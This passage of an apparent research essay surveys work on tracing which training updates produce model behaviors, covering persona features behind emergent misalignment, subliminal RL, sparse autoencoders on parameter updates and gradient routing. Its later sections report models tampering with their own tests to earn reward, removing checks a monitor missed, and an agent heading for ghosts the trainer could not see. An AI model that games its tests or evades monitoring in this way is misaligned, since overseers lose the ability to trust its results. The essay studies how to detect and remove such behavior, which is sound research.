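Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked further back, to pretraining. In four models, they found features that training on bad advice had strengthened, some of them connected with sarcasm, manipulation or attempts to get around a model's rules. Directly strengthening a single feature made one well-behaved model give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after training on bad advice. The features must have existed before that training, so the training amplified an existing influence.

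To find out where the features came from, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the features. The top documents included many stories about villains and domination. This is only a correlation, and the documents came from a public collection that may differ from the models' training data. Training on lightly edited versions of the top documents did not reliably produce coherent misalignment. Training on questions and answers that a language model wrote from those documents produced it in up to 10.4% of responses, compared with 4.0% when the source documents were chosen at random. The documents that best match an influence may therefore be poor at producing it.

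Emergent misalignment also occurs in reinforcement learning. Vetter and colleagues cite work by Jørgenvåg, Kaczér and others (2026) in which it occurred although the rewards seemed harmless. In such a case, searching for rewarded answers that look misaligned would turn up nothing suspicious.

### Similarity when every event contributes

The causal reading of the historical criterion makes good sense when the cause is concentrated in a subset of the training examples, as in OLMo 2's compliance with harmful requests. Those examples have something in common, and removing them weakens the behavior more than removing others does. In OLMo 3's sycophancy, no subset stands out. The dataset as a whole caused the change, but the selectivity test can't distinguish the chosen pairs from the others because they contribute about equally.

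One could still call the pairs similar because the same two teachers wrote them. The source of the pairs also mattered in the concentrated case. Twenty models had written OLMo 2's pairs, and removing the data from the worst four reduced harmful compliance by 84%, more than removing the top-ranked pairs did. In reinforcement learning, one could similarly group events by the judge or reward that scored them, which is how OpenAI found the Nerdy reward.

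Events could also count as similar if they push the parameters in the same direction. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) show that this can happen even when the events have nothing visible in common with the habit. Their student models wrote lists of made-up words or numbers, and a judge scored the lists. The judge was a copy of the student's original model that the experimenters had made to prefer one animal, such as elephants. Each student had a twin whose judge preferred a different animal. After 80 GRPO updates, the students had shifted towards their own judge's animal in 17 of the 46 valid versions of the experiment, although they never saw any text from a judge. The shifts were tiny, typically making the judge's animal about 7% more likely relative to the other.

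For a single update, the difference between the twins is approximately proportional to

Cov(d, k)

Here d is half the difference between the two judges' advantages for a list, and k is how much the list's log probability rises when the parameters move towards preferring the first animal. Suppose two lists are equally likely, one with d = 0.1 and k = 0.5 and the other with d = −0.1 and k = 0.3. The covariance of d and k is 0.01, so the student moves towards the first judge's animal even though neither list has anything to do with animals. The quantity k is an inner product of two gradients, like the one in a TracIn score. Kim and Choi could measure before training how well d and k matched, which helped predict where the preference would spread. Like Brown and Young's matrix, this measures similarity by effect without being circular.

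It would be awkward for shard theory, though, because the pairs that made OLMo 3 give in to challenges also improved its answers in other respects. Its sycophancy and much of its helpfulness would then belong to one shard, like the maze agent's pulls towards the cheese and the corner.

Kim and Choi's last step suggests a way to separate influences that share all their events. They split each reward into a part c that both judges had in common and a part s that differed between them, and trained students on

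r = c + α · s

The preference passed to the student as before when α was 1, but not when α was 0, even though the student still learned from every list. Setting α to 0 removed one component of every reinforcement event and left the events in place. Something similar may be possible for sycophancy. Blank and colleagues advise developers to use teachers that are about equally sycophantic. If a student of two such teachers, one much more capable than the other, still gave better answers but no longer caved in when challenged, the better answers and the caving in would have separate causes within the same training pairs.

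## Grouping and routing parameter updates

Kim and Choi knew which direction in parameter space to look for because they had chosen the animals. A researcher who does not know an agent's shards in advance would have to discover the directions that its training events share. Jacob Drori suggested a way to do this in a short 2025 post, *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*. He said he had picked "somewhat-arbitrary definitions" to quickly get something he could turn into code.

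### Shards as recurring directions

Drori replaces "reinforcement events" with parameter updates and treats each update as a data point. A sparse autoencoder finds directions that recur among the updates. Each direction is a shard, and two updates are similar if they contain the same shard.

A sparse autoencoder, which Du and colleagues trained on a model's internal activity, learns to rebuild its input from a few parts out of a larger stock. *SAEPO* (2026), which uses one to assign credit to single tokens, gives the standard form:

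f = σ(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec f + b

Here x is the input, x̂ is the reconstruction and b is an offset. The code f lists how much of each part the input contains, and σ sets most of its entries to zero. The columns of W_dec, called decoder vectors, are the parts. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |f_j|

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second the use of many parts. In Drori's version, x is a parameter update, so each decoder vector is a direction in which the parameters repeatedly moved.

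In an invented example with three parameters, suppose that d₁ = (2, 1, 0) strengthens a baby's reaching for juice, d₂ = (0, 1, 2) strengthens smiling at people, and some updates pool both kinds of event.

| Update | Change in the parameters | Amount of d₁ | Amount of d₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (0, 3, 6) | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | (2, 2, 2) | 1 | 1 |
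| 6 | (4, 3, 2) | 2 | 1 |

An autoencoder with two decoder vectors can rebuild all six updates exactly. Updates 1 and 2 are similar, updates 1 and 3 are not, and update 5 is similar to both 1 and 3 because it belongs to both shards. The whole run moves the parameters by (12, 12, 12). That total is not enough to recover d₁ and d₂, so the method needs the separate updates, not just the first and last checkpoints.

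The grouping also depends on the autoencoder's settings, so although an algorithm now determines which updates count as similar, the researcher still has to choose how finely it divides the history. If the autoencoder has four decoder vectors and can use only the strongest one for each update, it can again reconstruct every update exactly by giving updates 5 and 6 directions of their own. Update 5 then no longer counts as similar to update 1.

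An update also usually pools many rollouts, so it is not quite a reinforcement event. *SALT* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that under GRPO the gradients of single answers concentrate in a few shared directions and often have opposite signs along them, so much of their effect cancels. If two answers have equal and opposite gradients along d₁, their contributions cancel and the update shows neither. Clustering the gradients of single rollouts would avoid this but would require far more data.

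### Memory, size and sparsity

Storage is one of three practical problems that worried Drori. For a model with a billion parameters, each update takes 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, so 10,000 updates would fill 20 terabytes. He suggests studying a small subset of the parameters, or training the autoencoder alongside the agent and keeping only the latest updates.

The autoencoder would also be enormous. With 1,000 directions, its encoder and decoder would together need two trillion numbers. Drori addresses this by restricting each direction to a low-rank form, following *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025). For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 table of rank one is the product of one column and one row, so it takes 2,000 numbers to store instead of a million.

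Neither problem is serious for a small agent. The 2023 maze agent has 3.5 million parameters, so storing 10,000 of its updates at 32 bits per number would take 140 gigabytes. An autoencoder with 100 directions would need 700 million parameters.

Drori still worried that updates might not break down into a manageable number of directions, say about 100 at a time. He was hopeful because of a finding in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared published language models before and after reinforcement learning, in which it includes preference training, and found that only about 5 to 30% of the parameters had changed. Supervised training usually changed 85% or more.

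Even taken at face value, this finding offers Drori limited support. Five percent of a 7-billion-parameter model is still 350 million parameters. Mukherjee and colleagues found changes in nearly every layer, and the tables of changes had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, so they were not simple patterns repeated across many parameters. Changing few parameters is also different from moving in few directions. In the example above, update 5 changes every parameter but needs only two directions. A thousand updates that each changed a different parameter would be extremely sparse but share no direction.

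### Whether the sparsity finding has held up

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that most stored parameters look unchanged but gave a different explanation. Mukherjee and colleagues had counted a parameter as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues argued that a fixed cutoff is unreliable because BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, stores small numbers more finely than large ones. With a cutoff that scales with the parameter, they found that between 36 and 92% of parameters were unchanged. At a higher learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared.

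*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of parameters had a nonzero gradient at each training step, yet about 99% had the same BF16 value afterwards. Rounding to BF16 removes changes smaller than roughly 1/256 of a parameter's size. A parameter of 0.01 would have to move by about 0.00004 for its BF16 value to change, while a typical step is about 0.000003. Standard training also keeps a more precise copy of the parameters, in which these small steps add up, so about 13 steps in the same direction would change the rounded value.

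A researcher who clustered the rounded changes would therefore attribute the effect of the previous twelve steps to the thirteenth. Clustering the unrounded updates would avoid this error, but those updates are dense. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise reports that an update can be nearly dense in 32-bit numbers while the change in BF16 is about 99% sparse. Mukherjee and colleagues' finding is thus poor evidence that Drori's autoencoder would work.

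Other evidence is more encouraging. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) splits the total change in each table of parameters into simple rank-one components, ordered by size, and tests how much the largest contributes to reasoning. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), a model given only the largest component, scaled up to the size of the full change, reasons almost as well as the fully trained model. So the part of the change that matters may be simple even though the full change is not. But a total can be simpler than the updates that produced it, as (12, 12, 12) is. A component that accounts for reasoning in general is also much broader than a juice-shard.

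### The nearest experiment so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have tried Drori's proposal on reinforcement-learning updates. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) is the closest attempt, but it used supervised training. Rosser fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples through a small add-on with 2.2 million parameters, which kept storage manageable. Rosser then calculated a gradient for each example and used sparse dictionary learning, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, to find 500 recurring directions in the gradients.

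Most of the directions were noise or broad mixtures. Rosser scored each one by the average cosine between the gradients of the examples that contained it most strongly. Only 43 scored above 0.1, and five of those scored above 0.5. The best ones corresponded to kinds of task, such as correcting grammar or answering yes-or-no questions, rather than subjects such as history or science. Moving the parameters along the direction for bulleted lists raised the share of answers that used them from 33% to 94%, and moving the parameters the opposite way lowered it to zero.

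As in the invented example, the grouping depended on the settings. With a weak sparsity penalty, a typical direction applied to about 2,500 examples, or half the dataset. A penalty ten times as strong reduced this to about 100, and another tenfold increase reduced it to zero.

Rosser's results show that directions shared by training examples can correspond to recognizable behaviors and change them. They do not show where the model's own habit of writing lists came from, because Rosser did not retrain the model without those examples. The gradients also all came from one setting of the parameters, so they show how each example would push the model at that point, not how it pushed the model during training. Chrisman and colleagues' method has the same limitation, since it analyzes gradients at a finished network's parameters.

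### From a shared direction to a decision influence

Drori's proposal covers the historical half of the definition of a shard better than the half about the present, for which he suggests using directions found by parameter decomposition. In AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Sharkey explains that this method splits a network's parameters into components that add up to the original network. Each component should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies a method of this kind to a language model and edits the model's parameters by hand to change how it works.

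Parameter decomposition finds components from what a finished network does, while Drori's autoencoder would find directions from how the network changed. These components and directions may not match, because updates may share a direction for reasons unrelated to any particular influence. *PoEM* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning may move a model in certain directions whatever the reward. If nearly every update contained such a direction, the autoencoder would find it, and nearly all reinforcement events would count as similar.

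Grouping updates by which parameters they changed would be even less reliable. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that started from the same parameters but were trained on different data with different algorithms. In the layer they report, the changed parameters of any two models overlapped by about 58%, compared with about 43% expected by chance. Yet *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the changes in two reinforcement-trained models were nearly at right angles to each other in every layer. Two training runs can therefore change many of the same parameters in unrelated directions.

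Later training can also undo an early update. Suppose six more updates exactly reversed the six in the table. The baby would be back where it started, with neither influence, but an autoencoder trained on all twelve updates would still find d₁ and d₂.

Real models do lose some of their learning in this way. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) collected successful answers from reinforcement-learning runs and used them as supervised training data, either in their original order or shuffled. In one programming test, the model trained in the original order gained 41.8 percentage points when each problem was counted at its best result during training, but it had lost 12.4 of those points by the end. The model trained on shuffled answers lost only 4.3 points. The order of events therefore affects which of their effects survive, and an autoencoder that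 treats updates as an unordered collection does not account for that order.

Even with these problems, Drori's method could supply the rule for similarity that a full test of the historical criterion needs. An experimenter could choose the autoencoder's settings on one training run, then use the autoencoder to pick a set of similar updates in another. She would then check whether the direction those updates share matches a component of the finished network, and retrain with the updates suppressed to see whether the matching influence weakens.

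### Deciding where an update goes

Gradient routing avoids the search for directions by fixing in advance which parts of the network each event can change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method, and Turner was one of the team. In its simplest form, a training example z changes part k of the network by

θ_k ← θ_k + α · m_k(z) · g_k(z)

where g_k(z) is the usual push on that part, α is the learning rate, and the mask m_k(z) is 1 if the example may change the part and 0 if it may not. In practice the team usually puts the mask on a layer's output a, replacing it with

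m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

The term stop(a) has the same value as a, but no gradient passes back through it. The mask therefore changes what the network learns from the example without changing the layer's output or the network's answer.

Cloud and colleagues tested this on an agent in a 5 by 5 grid with a diamond on one square and a ghost on another. They wanted the agent to reach the diamond rather than the ghost, but the trainer could only sometimes see which one it had reached. The agent could see which squares the trainer could check. Its network had two modules, one for diamonds and one for ghosts, and a gate that mixed their outputs. When the trainer could see where an episode had ended, the update changed only the matching module and trained the gate to use that module alone. Other episodes produced ordinary updates, which could change both modules.

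After 20,000 updates, the team tested the agent in 512 random grids using only its diamond module. When 5% of squares could be checked, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much checking. Even at 1%, it had learned something useful. Another agent was trained with a penalty for reaching ghosts that applied only when the trainer could see them. It learned to avoid those ghosts and go to nearby ones the trainer could not see.

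Routing helps with tracing because the researcher knows part of each module's history by construction. For example, episodes that the trainer saw end at a diamond never directly changed the ghost module. The researcher knows less when the trainer rarely checks where episodes end, because most episodes could then change both modules. Routed episodes can also affect the other module indirectly, by changing where the agent goes next.

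### Routing in language models

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to an 8-billion-parameter language model. For each arithmetic puzzle, the model returned both a solution and the program that tested it, so it could earn reward by tampering with the test. An automatic monitor caught answers that replaced the test with one that always passed, but missed subtler cheating. The paper also describes work by Shilov and others (2025) that used routing in pretraining to remove unwanted knowledge.

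The team froze the original parameters and added two sets of new neurons, called the retain and forget adapters. Answers the monitor flagged updated only the forget adapter, while all other puzzle answers updated both. The retain adapter also learned from separate programming problems where cheating was impossible. After training, the team deleted the forget adapter.

Before the deletion, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers. Afterwards it almost never cheated in any way, and on a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, it solved about 16 percentage points more than it had before training. Penalizing flagged answers worked less well. The model stopped replacing the test, but in about 26% of answers it removed one of the test's checks, which the monitor did not detect.

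It is less clear why the retain adapter did not learn the kinds of cheating that the monitor missed. One possible explanation is absorption, an effect Cloud and colleagues had proposed. Once routed examples have built a useful feature in one part of the network, related examples without labels also use and strengthen it there, so there is less to gain from learning it elsewhere. When they routed the word "California" to one position in a language model's internal activity, related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with that position too. If absorption is strong, a module's history could be fairly clear even when most events have no label.

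Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak. A simpler explanation for the puzzle experiment is that other kinds of cheating never became common because the model was already earning reward by replacing the test and had little to gain from them. If so, the method worked partly by changing which reinforcement events occurred, as did the penalty that Zhao and colleagues used.

We cannot use gradient routing to learn how influences form in ordinary training, because its masks help create the separation we want to explain. In Ward and colleagues' control runs, which had no masks, both adapters learned from every answer. Deleting one of them left a model that still cheated in about 22% of its answers, so the tendency to cheat was not confined to the deleted adapter. Likewise, an agent trained without masks might learn separate influences towards diamonds and ghosts, or a single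 influence towards whichever object is nearer, and we cannot tell which by studying the masked agent.

The diamond and ghost grid would still be a good place to try Drori's proposal. The agent has only about 273,000 parameters, so 10,000 gradients would take about 11 gigabytes. A researcher could train it without masks, save the gradients of single episodes and record whether each one ended at a diamond or a ghost. She would then train the autoencoder without these labels. If it found one direction mainly in ghost episodes, she could start a new run, suppress the episodes that contained that direction, and see whether the agent still learned to seek diamonds but no longer went to ghosts.
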